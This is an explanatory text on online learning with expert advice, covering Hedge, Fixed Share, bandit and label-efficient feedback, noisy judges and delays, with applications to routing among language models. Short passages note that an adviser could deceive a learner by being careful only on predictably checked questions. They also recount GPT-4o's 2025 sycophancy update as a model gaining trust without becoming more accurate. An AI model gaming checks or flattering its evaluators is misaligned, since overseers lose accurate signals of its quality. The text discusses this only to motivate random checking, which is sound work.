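The learner can avoid this dependence by sorting the questions by subject herself. She treats "the doctor on medicine" and "the doctor on law" as two specialists, each with its own weight and record, and does the same for the lawyer. If every question has exactly one subject, this is the same as running Hedge separately for each subject. In the opening example, Hedge guarantees at most about 269 expected errors with one weight per adviser, and at most 76 with one weight for each adviser on each subject.

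Subjects may also overlap. A question about medical malpractice can wake the specialists in both medicine and law, and the guarantee still holds for each of them. A related problem in statistics is multi-group learning, where one prediction rule has to do well on each of several groups. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes how Tosh and Hsu reduced that problem to sleeping experts in 2022.

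The computation stays manageable. With ten advisers and 25 subjects, there are 10²⁵ ways to assign an adviser to each subject, but the learner needs only 250 weights, one for each adviser on each subject, to compete with the best assignment.

The shortage is in the data, because every new subject leaves fewer scored answers for each of the others. For ten advisers and 1,000 questions in subjects of equal size, the regret limit against the best adviser in each subject rises as follows:

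| Subjects | Questions per subject | Limit on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 34 |
| 5 | 200 | 76 |
| 25 | 40 | 170 |
| 100 | 10 | 339 |

A finer division into subjects improves the guarantee only if using the best adviser for each subject avoids more errors than the division adds to the limit. Going from one subject to 25 adds 136 to the limit. The best adviser in the running example makes only 100 errors in total, so even perfect specialists in all 25 subjects could not make up for the increase.

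Short records also make lucky advisers look better than they are. If each of ten advisers is right 70% of the time, the luckiest will typically score about 81% on a subject with 40 questions.

The learner can keep specialists for both broad and narrow subjects, so she doesn't have to choose one level of detail in advance. A question about heart disease then wakes the specialists for cardiology, for medicine and for questions in general. Freund and colleagues use this idea for decision graphs, which sort each case through a series of tests. If the best division uses k specialists out of m, with exactly one of the k awake in every round, the learner's log loss exceeds that division's by at most k ln(m/k).

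With one general heading, five fields, 25 subfields and ten advisers, there are 310 specialists. If the best division is the five fields, the extra log loss is at most 20.6, compared with 11.5 if she had known the division beforehand. If she needs all 25 subfields, the limits are 63 and 58. The limit depends mainly on how many subjects she needs to separate, rather than how many she allowed for.

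Kalnishkan found this kind of overlap useful when forecasting a measure of share-price variability from option trades. Each specialist covered a range of exercise prices. He concludes that "even poor predictors work well somewhere", since the specialists for the widest ranges did poorly on their own but improved the combined forecast when added to those for narrower ranges.

### Sending questions to different language models

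A router is a program that sends each question to one of several language models, often according to the question's subject. Most routers learn before use, from a fixed set of scored answers, rather than round by round. They are usually built to save money by using an expensive model only where it helps.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings for *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, and no setting beat a random choice between two well-chosen models. They used 800 questions from eight categories, including mathematics, coding and office work. The random router sent a fixed share of questions to a strong model and the rest to a cheaper one, with the share set so that its total cost equalled that of the commercial router. The commercial routers were between 1.0 and 10.5 percentage points less accurate. The smallest gap, which was within the margin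 of error, was for a router that Wang and colleagues had fitted on their own training data. Some of the routers could not use the newest models, but none beat even a random choice among the models it could use.

Most of these routers sent nearly all questions from the same source to one model, regardless of difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn that a router trained on difficult mathematics may learn to send even simple sums to the expensive model. They also measured specialisation among the 26 models in their study and found it too weak to exploit. If one model is better than another at almost every subject, separate records for each subject add little to the overall record. Their own router, which sends harder questions to the stronger model, did no better than random choice.

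Small models differ more. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models of about 7 billion parameters on 15 sets of questions and found that different models led in mathematics, coding and logic. The best routers were almost as accurate as giving each set to the model that did best on it, so most of their gain probably came from telling broad subjects apart. They did badly on questions that few models could answer. When at most three of the 20 models were right, one leading router found a right answer 24.6% of the time. With 13 large models to choose from, several routers did no better than the best single model.

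Even when routing helps, the gain over the best single model can be small. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) reports that routing improved accuracy by 0.97 percentage points over the best model, which was right 78.82% of the time.

A track record in some subjects can still be of some use in others. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers on 4,722 questions in science, technology and mathematics, then tested them on 3,503 questions in the humanities and social sciences. The routers were 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than when trained on a mixture of subjects.

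## What if the best adviser changes over time?

Suppose adviser A errs on 10% of the first 500 questions and 30% of the last 500, while B does the reverse. The other eight advisers err 30% of the time throughout. Someone who followed A for the first 500 questions and B for the rest would make about 100 errors. A and B each make about 200, and Hedge makes slightly more, so its regret is small even though it makes about twice as many errors as someone who switched at the right time.

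Halfway through, A has made 100 fewer errors than B and has about 780,000 times B's weight. Hedge gives them equal weight only when their error totals are equal, so to catch up B must make 100 fewer errors than A from then on, which takes all of the remaining 500 questions. Even if A were now always wrong and B always right, catching up would take 100 questions, and the learner would get nearly all of them wrong. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because the weights still become equal only when the error totals do.

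Shifting regret is a stricter standard, which compares the learner with the best sequence of advisers that switches at most k times. Without a limit on the number of switches, the standard would be impossible to meet. If one adviser always says yes and another always says no, some sequence of switches between them is right every time, even when coin tosses decide the answers.

### A floor under every weight

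Littlestone and Warmuth modified weighted majority so that an adviser's weight never falls too low to recover. The learner skips the penalty for an adviser whose share of the total weight is already at or below γ/N, where γ (gamma) is a small number that she chooses. The mistake bound applies separately to each segment of the series, however the series is divided, so she doesn't need to know when the best adviser changes. With ten advisers, b = ½ and γ = 0.01, she makes at most 27 + 2.47m mistakes in a segment whose best adviser makes m. In the example, where the best adviser in each half makes 50 errors, the bound totals about 301 mistakes, compared with 490 for ordinary weighted majority.

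A floor works for Hedge too. If every adviser keeps a share of at least 0.001, the leader among ten advisers has at most 0.991, or 991 times a rival's share. At the running example's learning rate of 0.136, the rival draws level after gaining at most

ln 991 / 0.136 ≈ 51 errors

on the leader, however large the leader's earlier advantage was. In the example, B therefore catches up after about 255 questions instead of 500.

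The floor helps only if the learner keeps scoring advisers she hardly ever follows. She follows an adviser with a share of 0.001 about once in 1,000 questions. If she saw only the results of advice she followed, B could improve without her noticing. She therefore has to keep asking low-ranked advisers for answers, which may cost money.

The floor must also be lower in a larger pool. With 1,000 advisers, a floor of 0.001 each would use up all the weight and leave every adviser with the same amount. If she reserves 1% of the weight for the floors, each adviser's floor is 0.00001, and an adviser who has fallen that low may have to make 85 fewer errors than the leader to recover.

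### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a method called Fixed Share, which redistributes a small part of the weight after every round. Let pᵢ be adviser i's share of the weight, and ℓᵢ its loss in the round. The learner updates the shares in two steps:

1. She lowers them as in Hedge: vᵢ = pᵢe^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼe^(−ηℓⱼ).
2. She takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally: new pᵢ = (1−α)vᵢ + α/N.

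With ten advisers and α = 0.01, each adviser receives 0.001 in every round, so no share falls below that. A rival again overtakes the leader after gaining at most 51 errors on it, and often fewer, because the rival receives new weight while catching up. If B is right every time and everyone else is wrong, B overtakes A after about 36 questions.

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* describes the method as ordinary Bayesian updating when α = 0 and as memoryless when α = 1. For values in between, under log loss with η = 1, the method updates like a Bayesian who believes that in each round the good adviser is redrawn at random with probability α.

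Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a bound for losses between 0 and 1. Against any sequence of advisers with k switches,

regret ≤ [(k+1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T−k−1) ln(1/(1−α))] / η + ηT/8

With no switches and α = 0, this is Hedge's bound. Each switch adds about ln(N/α)/η, because the new best adviser may start with a share as low as α/N. In every other round, redistribution removes at most a fraction α of the best adviser's share, which gives the term with 1−α.

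If the learner knows k, the best α is k/(T−1). For ten advisers and 1,000 questions, with η tuned as well, the limits are:

| Switches | Limit on regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 79 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 5 | 151 |
| 10 | 202 |

In the opening example, one switch saves 100 errors and raises the limit by 45, so the guarantee improves from 234 expected errors to 179.

She could instead run Hedge and treat each sequence of advisers with exactly five switches as a single adviser. There are about 5 billion billion such sequences, and Hedge's limit for that pool would be 147. Fixed Share guarantees a limit of 151 with only ten weights.

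Fixed Share also limits regret over short periods. If the learner tunes it for stretches of 100 questions, her expected regret on every stretch of that length is at most about 20, whatever happened before. Hedge doesn't guarantee this, and its regret can be close to 100 in the 100 questions after A turns bad.

### The price when nothing changes

A learner who keeps some weight on poor advisers sometimes follows them. With ten advisers and a fixed floor of 0.001 on each one's weight, this raises the regret limit over 1,000 questions from 34 to 44. Fixed Share with α = 0.01 and the same learning rate raises the limit to 108, because it adds weight to poor advisers even when they are above the floor, and they lose that weight slowly at such a low learning rate. Tuning Fixed Share for a single switch reduces α to 0.001 and raises the learning rate to 0.32. The limit is then 50 if the switch never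 comes.

### Returning to an earlier favourite

Fixed Share divides the fraction α equally, so an adviser who used to be the best gets no more of it than one who never was. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) studied cases where the best adviser alternates among a few members of a large pool. Their learner divides α according to the advisers' past shares, which in the simplest version means the average share each adviser has had so far.

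Suppose A held nearly all the weight for half of the series and then lost it to B. With α = 0.01, A's share cannot fall below about 0.005 at that point, so A can regain the lead after making about 39 fewer errors than B. Under Fixed Share, A would need to make up to 51 fewer errors, or up to 85 fewer in a pool of 1,000. Using past shares therefore helps more in larger pools.

An adviser that learns may rely on outdated data. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) describes an adviser that predicts ones and zeros from the proportion of ones so far. After 100 ones and then 100 zeros, it puts the chance that the next digit is a one at 50%. If a second block of ones now begins, the adviser would predict much better if it remembered only the first block, because it would put that chance at 99%. The paper's method obtains such predictions, but the learner must know how the adviser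 works internally.

### When an AI adviser gets a new model

An AI adviser's track record may become misleading when the model behind it is replaced. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this by asking three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its rate of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

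| Questions | GPT-5.4 correct | GPT-5.5 correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct | Reliably better / worse from 5.5 to 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | 63.4% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 7.6% / 4.4% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 45.7% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 9.0% / 15.0% |
| Following instructions | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 6.7% / 13.3% |

In all three comparisons between versions, the new version did reliably better on some questions in each set and reliably worse on others. The overall averages moved by 1.4 to 7.3 points between consecutive versions, much less than the 20-point gap between the best adviser and the rest in the running example. So the old record is a fair guide to a new version's overall accuracy, though not precise enough to rank close rivals. It is a weaker guide to accuracy on particular subjects. With GPT-5.5, accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%,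 although the overall knowledge score rose. With GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on the medical questions rose to 74.4%. Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models had room to change, so the changes may be smaller in ordinary use.

How much an adviser has declined also depends on how the learner scores it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points under a scoring rule that allows small departures from the required format. The new version therefore deserves less trust when a program needs the exact format, though a person reading the answers may notice no difference.

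How much carries over also depends on the size of the update and the wording of the task. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results. Major overhauls caused severe losses on some tasks, and one of two standard prompts led to many more losses than the other in nearly every model family. It is also hard to predict which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

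The learner doesn't have to choose between keeping the whole record and discarding it. On the day of the update she can divide part of the weight equally, as in a single large step of Fixed Share. Suppose the AI adviser has nearly all the weight and a lead of 100 errors, with ten advisers and η = 0.136:

| Part of the weight she divides | Most this adds to her regret limit if the new version stays best | Errors a rival must gain if the new version is bad |
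|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 51 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 33 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 18 |
| All | 17 | 0 |

Dividing 10% adds less than one error and removes two-thirds of the obstacle to switching. A full restart also discards what she knew about the other nine advisers, so it makes sense only if she has good reason to think the old record no longer applies.

If the old version remains available, she can keep it and add the new one as a separate adviser. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) gives a method for pools that grow this way. Under log loss, if one newcomer arrives at question 500 of 1,000, the learner's total loss from then on exceeds the newcomer's by at most 8.3.

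Their newcomers have no connection with earlier advisers. In *Regret Minimization for Branching Experts* (Gofer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2013), new advisers branch off from existing ones, which is closer to the case of a model descended from an older version. Wu, Hong and Lu (2021) report in *Lifelong Learning with Branching Experts* that this problem is harder than with a fixed pool if an opponent sets the losses, but no harder if the losses are random.

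### Changes without a new name

A learner who knows the date of a change can restart Hedge on that day. With one change halfway through 1,000 questions, her total regret against the best adviser in each half is at most 48. If she doesn't know the date, she can use Fixed Share tuned for one switch, which guarantees total regret of at most 79.

Providers don't always announce when they change a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online access points to language models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and compared the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year. However, only 23% of the access points available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, provide the necessary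 probabilities. A detected change might also be in the hardware, and the test doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

An adviser sometimes changes and then changes back before its track record can show the difference. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. After such a reversal, the record from before the update is relevant again, so a learner who kept the old weights can return to them.

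The settings around a model can matter as much as the model itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change on April 7. A software fault and a new instruction to be brief also reduced quality that spring, while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic says that it at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems. Programs that called the same models directly rather than through Claude Code were unaffected, so their users had no reason to discount the models' earlier record.

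## What if many answers are never checked, or are checked badly?

Nearly all the guarantees so far require the learner to see the correct answer after every question. In practice she may see only how her own choice turned out, or be able to check only a few answers. She may also depend on a judge who is sometimes wrong.

### Seeing only the result of one's own choice

Suppose a housing manager has 1,000 repair jobs to give out, one at a time, and ten contractors to choose from. After each job she sees whether that repair held, but she never finds out how the other nine would have done. If she ran Hedge on the failures she saw, the contractor she hired most often would lose the most weight, simply because they had the most chances to fail.

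Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback, corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. If the manager hires a contractor who had a 20% chance of being chosen and the repair fails, she records a loss of 5 (1 divided by 0.2) for that contractor and 0 for the others. A contractor whose repair would fail has a 20% chance of a recorded loss of 5 and otherwise gets 0, which averages to the true loss of 1. The recorded losses are right on average for all ten contractors, including those she seldom hires.

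They also fluctuate much more than the true losses, and this raises the regret. In the proof that Seldin gives, each round adds η/2 times the weighted average of the squared scores. Under full feedback this average is at most 1. Under Exp3 a contractor hired with probability p can have a squared score of 1/p², but it occurs with probability p and the average weights it by p again, so each contractor adds at most 1. With K contractors the total is at most K, and

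regret ≤ ln K / η + ηKT/2

With the best learning rate, this becomes √(2KT ln K). For ten contractors and 1,000 jobs the limit is 215, compared with 34 for Hedge under full feedback. A factor of √10, or about 3.2, comes from seeing one result per job instead of ten. The remaining factor of two comes from the proof, because the sharper inequality used to get 34 works only for losses of at most 1, and Exp3's scores can be far larger.

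A limit of 215 extra failures is not much use over 1,000 jobs. If the best contractor fails 100 times and the others 300 times each, Exp3 guarantees at most 315 expected failures, while picking one contractor at random and never switching gives an expected 280. Over 100,000 jobs with the same failure rates, Exp3 guarantees at most about 12,100 expected failures, while the random pick averages 28,000.

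No method can do much better than Exp3 against every sequence. Seldin argues that when 1,000 jobs are divided among 10 contractors, each gets 100 on average, which is too few to tell someone who fails half the time from someone who fails slightly less often. The lowest regret any method can guarantee with K contractors and T jobs is therefore proportional to √(KT). Tsallis-INF, a newer method, achieves this without the logarithmic factor in Exp3's bound.

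The problem is easier if failure rates are steady. Suppose there are only two contractors, and the manager knows that one fails 20 percentage points less often than the other, but not which one. She can divide the first 369 jobs equally between them and give the rest to whichever did better. By Seldin's formula, her expected regret is at most 47. About 37 of that comes from the jobs she gives to the worse contractor during the trial, and 10 from the small chance that she picks the worse contractor afterwards.

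These problems all arise because the result depends on whom the manager chooses. A learner can score every adviser against the correct answer to a factual question, so if she has ten advisers, she should collect all ten answers where she can. If she saves money by consulting only one adviser per question, she has the same problem as the manager, which she could have avoided.

Some feedback falls between these two cases. In his 2026 foreword to *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes a learner who picks one of ten labels and finds out only whether she was correct. If she was, she can score every adviser. Otherwise, she knows only that the advisers who gave the same label were also wrong. His other example is a spam filter that gets feedback only on emails that reach the inbox. Users don't complain about messages they never saw, so a filter that blocks too much good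 mail looks better than it is. The remedy, similar to Exp3, is to deliver a small random share of the blocked messages and divide any error found among them by the probability of delivery.

### When advisers recommend actions

Ten doctors advising on a choice between two treatments are easier to learn about than ten contractors. If the patient gets treatment A, the learner can use the result to score every doctor who recommended A. Exp4 extends Exp3 to this case. Suppose the learner had a 60% probability of choosing treatment A, chose it, and it failed. She records a loss of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for each doctor who recommended A and 0 for each who recommended B. A doctor who was evenly divided between the two gets half that loss, about 0.83.

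With N advisers and K possible actions, regret is at most √(2KT ln N). Ten doctors, two treatments and 1,000 patients give a limit of 96, compared with 215 for the contractors. With 1,000 doctors, the limit rises only to 166. The number of possible actions matters much more than the number of advisers, because the learner has to try an action to see its result but can listen to all the advisers every time.

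### Checking a random sample

Sometimes the learner could score everybody if it knew the correct answer, but finding that answer is expensive. A company might need a lawyer to spend an hour checking each AI-written contract clause, or a laboratory might have to run an experiment. Helmbold and Panizza introduced this problem in 1997 as label-efficient prediction. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives upper and lower limits on regret that match up to a constant.

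The method is Hedge with a biased coin. If the learner can afford about m checks in T questions, she checks each answer with probability m/T. When she checks, she divides every adviser's loss by m/T, and otherwise she leaves the weights alone. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that her expected regret is at most

T √(2 ln N / m)

For ten advisers and 1,000 questions:

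| Checks | Limit on expected regret |
|---|---|
| 500 | 96 |
| 250 | 136 |
| 100 | 215 |
| 50 | 303 |

With 100 checks, the limit is the same as for Exp3. Both learners see a tenth of the 10,000 possible scores. The manager sees one contractor's result in every round, while this learner sees all ten advisers' results in one round in ten.

The limit on regret per question is √(2 ln N / m), where N is the number of advisers and m is the number of checks. It does not depend on the number of questions. With ten advisers, the learner needs about 1,840 checks to bring the limit down to 0.05, whether she faces 10,000 questions or a million. With a million questions, she checks fewer than one answer in 500. She can even have no regret in the technical sense, meaning that her average regret per question tends to zero, while the share of answers she checks also falls towards zero, as long as the number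 of checks grows somewhat faster than the logarithm of the number of questions.

These limits hold on average, and a single series of questions can turn out much worse. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also give a limit that holds with any chosen probability. For 100 checks in 1,000 questions and a probability of 95%, that limit is above 1,000, so it guarantees nothing.

They also describe a "lazy" version for learners who want to avoid changing advisers often. The learner follows the same adviser until the next check, so she changes at most once per check. The limit on expected regret stays the same, as long as the correct answers don't depend on whom she follows.

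### Why checks should be random

A learner who checks only answers that look suspicious can come to trust the worse adviser, because she misses the errors that look fine. Suppose A makes 300 errors in 1,000 questions, of which 50 look odd, and B makes 100 errors that all look odd. If she checks every odd-looking answer, she finds 50 errors by A and 100 by B, so she trusts B less. If she checks 100 questions at random, she can expect to find 30 errors by A and 10 by B. An adviser who wants to deceive her can exploit any predictable rule for choosing which answers to check, by being careful only on the questions she will check.

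She can still check some questions more often than others if every check keeps an element of chance and she divides each loss by the probability of that particular check. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, work out how rarely she can check without weakening Hedge's guarantee. If a share x of the weight is behind "yes", it is enough to check with probability

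4x(1−x) + η/3

or always, if this exceeds 1. At the running example's learning rate of 0.136, the probabilities are:

| Weight behind the leading answer | Chance of checking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 89% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 5% |

Her expected regret is still at most 34, the same bound as if she had checked every answer. Close votes are worth checking more often because advisers with substantial weight disagree, and a check can show which of them are right. When advisers with nearly all the weight agree, she rarely catches an error, but each one she catches has a large effect. At 99% agreement, one wrong answer she catches counts as about 12 errors and cuts the weight of everyone who gave it by about 80%.

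How much this reduces checking depends on the advisers. If the vote is close every time, she has to check almost every answer, and no method can avoid this while keeping regret near the optimum on every sequence. If one adviser is better than all the others by a steady margin Δ, Castro and colleagues show that the number of checks over T questions is roughly √T/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. With a margin of 0.2, she would check about 790 of 1,000 answers, but only about 25,000 of a million, or 2.5%.

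The rule is simpler if one adviser is known to be perfect, as in the halving algorithm. When all the remaining advisers agree, they must be right, so the learner doesn't need to check. If one of eight remaining advisers disagrees, checking a third of the time is enough to keep her expected number of mistakes to at most log₂ N.

A learner who checks mainly when advisers disagree finds out which advisers are better, but learns little about how often they are right. All ten may be wrong together on many questions. These shared errors don't add to her regret, since no adviser did better, but they matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on the group. To measure them, she needs to check a plain random sample of questions, or divide each error she finds by the chance that she would check that question.

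### When the judge is wrong

Now suppose a judge marks every answer but gets some wrong. Random errors slow the learner down. If the judge is mistaken about the correct answer on a fraction r of the questions, independently of what the advisers say, an adviser who errs at rate e has a recorded error rate of r + (1−2r)e. With r = 20%, the best adviser in the running example appears to err 26% of the time instead of 10%, and the others 38% instead of 30%. The best adviser still ranks first, but the gap Δ narrows from 20 percentage points to 12. Since the number of questions needed to find the best adviser grows with 1/Δ², she needs nearly three times as many.

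The guarantee weakens by the same factor as the gap. Hedge limits her regret on the judge's record to 34, but each unit of true regret appears there as only 1−2r units, so her true expected regret is at most 34/(1−2r). That is about 57 for r = 20% and 170 for r = 40%. If an enemy chose which 200 answers to falsify, the earlier formula for false records would give a limit of 434.

Systematic errors in checking lead her to the wrong adviser. Suppose a persuasive adviser errs 30% of the time, but the judge accepts four out of five of his wrong answers because they sound convincing. His recorded error rate is then 6%. The best adviser errs 10% of the time, and the judge catches every error. After 1,000 questions, the persuasive adviser has about 40 fewer recorded errors than the best adviser and over 200 times the weight. This false lead keeps growing with more questions.

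Even an honest and fairly competent judge can have this effect. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of the questions and marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from his own. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the judge's, then has a recorded error rate of 22%. An adviser who correctly guesses the judge's answers and repeats them has a perfect record, despite being wrong 15% of the time. The learner ends up following the second adviser, so she can't benefit from anyone who knows more than the judge. An AI model that becomes more eager to please, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI's update of April 2025, could likewise gain weight without becoming more accurate.

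Careful checks on a random sample of answers help, but having the same judge mark more answers doesn't. In the example of the persuasive adviser, a thorough check of 100 random questions would find about 30 errors by that adviser and 10 by the best one. In most samples, the difference would be too large to be luck. If the learner distrusts the ordinary marks, she can ignore them and learn only from the thorough checks, with the limit of 215 that applies to any 100 random checks. The thorough checker must be harder to persuade than the first judge, or the checks would confirm the same false record.

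### Can agreement replace correct answers?

If nobody knows the correct answers, the learner can still see how often her advisers agree, and under strong assumptions this is enough to work out how accurate each of them is. Suppose A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions and err independently. Two advisers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for accuracies p_A and p_B the agreement rate is

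a_AB = p_A p_B + (1−p_A)(1−p_B)

Write c for an adviser's edge over guessing, 2p−1. The equation then becomes 2a_AB − 1 = c_A c_B. Three advisers form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three edges:

c_A = √((2a_AB − 1)(2a_AC − 1) / (2a_BC − 1))

If A agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and B and C agree with each other 58% of the time, then c_A is 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. The learner has to assume that the advisers are better than chance, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three reversed every answer.

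The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for larger groups in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each adviser's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats the two steps until the answers stop changing.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. One of their methods searches for the accuracies that best explain how often the models agree. Another estimates each model's accuracy by comparing its answers with a preliminary vote. Both then turn the estimates into weights, using a version of the log-odds formula extended to questions with more than two options. They tested four models from 2024 on three tasks: predicting which of two answers people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU),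 and predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers (ARMMAN).

| Questions | Majority vote | Weights estimated from agreement | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The weights improved on the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. With four weaker models, the gain could exceed nine points. On MMLU, the best single model was still more accurate, but someone without the correct answers would not know which model that was.

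Ai and colleagues also tested a well-known rule for human crowds, which picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than expected from how the others voted. It did worse than a simple majority in their simulations. In one of their examples, two advisers are always right, two toss coins, and both coins land on the wrong answer, so the vote is tied two to two. Because the good advisers always agree, their agreement is unsurprising, and the rule discounts their votes and picks the coin-tossers' answer. Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule to give such agreement more credit, and the reversed rule beat the majority on all three tasks.

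Giving models credit for agreeing is a mistake when they agree because they share errors. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the majority was right 17% of the time and the agreement-based weights 25%, the same as random guessing among four options. These questions are hard for any vote because they were selected for shared errors, but they are also where a learner most needs help.

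Copies cause a more serious failure. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are the same model under two names and right 70% of the time. A agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions, and they always agree with each other. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C and only 66% for A. More unchecked questions would not correct this, because the agreement rates are already exact. Fifty random questions with known answers probably would, since B and C would each get about 15 of them wrong and A about five.

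## What happens when the outcome is known only much later?

Until an outcome is known, the learner keeps making decisions with weights based only on older questions. A doctor may wait months to see whether a treatment worked, and a ten-year forecast can't be checked for ten years.

The delay is the number of rounds between a decision and its feedback. In the running example it has been zero, because the correct answer to question 1 arrives before question 2. With a delay of 99, the correct answer to question 1 arrives just after the learner answers question 100, so she can first use it on question 101.

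### Taking turns

*On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) solved the problem for a constant delay D by dividing the questions among D+1 independent copies of a learning method. With a delay of 99, the learner keeps 100 copies of Hedge. The first copy answers questions 1, 101, 201 and so on, and the second answers 2, 102, 202 and so on. Each copy can then learn from the result of one question before answering its next, but it handles only ten of the 1,000 questions.

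Hedge's bound for a copy with T/(D+1) questions is √(T ln N / (2(D+1))). Adding up the D+1 copies gives

regret ≤ (D+1) × √(T ln N / (2(D+1))) = √((D+1) T ln N / 2)

The sum is a valid limit because each copy is compared with the best adviser on its own questions. Together, those advisers make no more errors on their separate sets of questions than the best adviser overall makes on all of them.

| Delay | Copies | Questions per copy | Limit on total regret |
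|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 34 |
| 9 | 10 | 100 | 107 |
| 24 | 25 | 40 | 170 |
| 99 | 100 | 10 | 339 |

A limit of 339 allows 439 errors in the running example, more than the 280 expected from picking one adviser at random. The guarantee is better than a random pick only when the delay is at most 27 rounds.

### Why the worst case is so bad

If feedback arrives D rounds late, an opponent can exploit the delay by changing the outcomes only once every D+1 rounds. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes this argument.

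Suppose the opponent divides the 1,000 questions into ten blocks of 100. Within a block, every adviser repeats the same advice and the correct answer stays the same. The learner sees no results from a block until she has answered all 100 questions in it. After the first result, the other 99 add no information. She therefore gets ten informative results instead of 1,000, and misjudging a block can lead to 100 errors.

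If fair coin flips determine the advice and the correct answer for each block, she can expect to be wrong on half of the questions, while the luckiest of ten advisers will be wrong in about 2.6 of the ten blocks on average. No method can therefore guarantee a regret below about 238. Hedge's limit of 339 is higher because Hedge isn't exactly optimal for ten questions. If each copy used the best possible method for its own short series, taking turns would give the best possible guarantee for the delayed problem too.

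### When no result arrives in time

If the delay is as long as the whole series, the learner makes every decision with her starting weights. The construction then needs 1,000 copies of Hedge, each used for only one question. In the running example, she follows a random adviser each time and can expect 280 errors. The formula gives a limit of 1,073, more than the number of questions.

Suppose five advisers always say yes and the other five always say no. One group may be right every time, but the learner can't find out which until the end. She can keep her expected regret to 500 by tossing a coin, and no method can guarantee less. She would need evidence from outside this record to trust one adviser more than another.

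Regret can stay this bad even if results keep coming in forever. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays*, give the example of delays that grow like t log t, where t is the number of the question. By the end of a series of 1,000 questions, the learner has results for only about the first 160 and none from the second half. An opponent can make all advisers equally good in the first half and one of them perfect in the second. Her regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method she uses. The outlook is better if chance produces the outcomes. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) shows that convergence is possible in that setting even with no upper limit on the delays.

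### Using every result as it arrives

Having the copies take turns wastes information. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, object that each copy learns from only part of the record and that the copies never share what they learn. With a delay of 99, each copy learns from only one of every 100 results.

The learner can instead keep a single set of weights and update it whenever a result comes in. For losses between 0 and 1, Korotin and colleagues prove that

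regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8 + ηS/4

where S is the sum of the delays over all questions. The first two terms are Hedge's usual bound. The third allows for the results still on their way when she decides, and it grows with the learning rate because a high rate lets the missing results matter more. With a delay of 99, S is about 94,000, and the best learning rate falls from 0.136 to about 0.01. Each error then cuts an adviser's weight by only 1%. The limit on regret is 467, somewhat worse than the 339 for separate copies.

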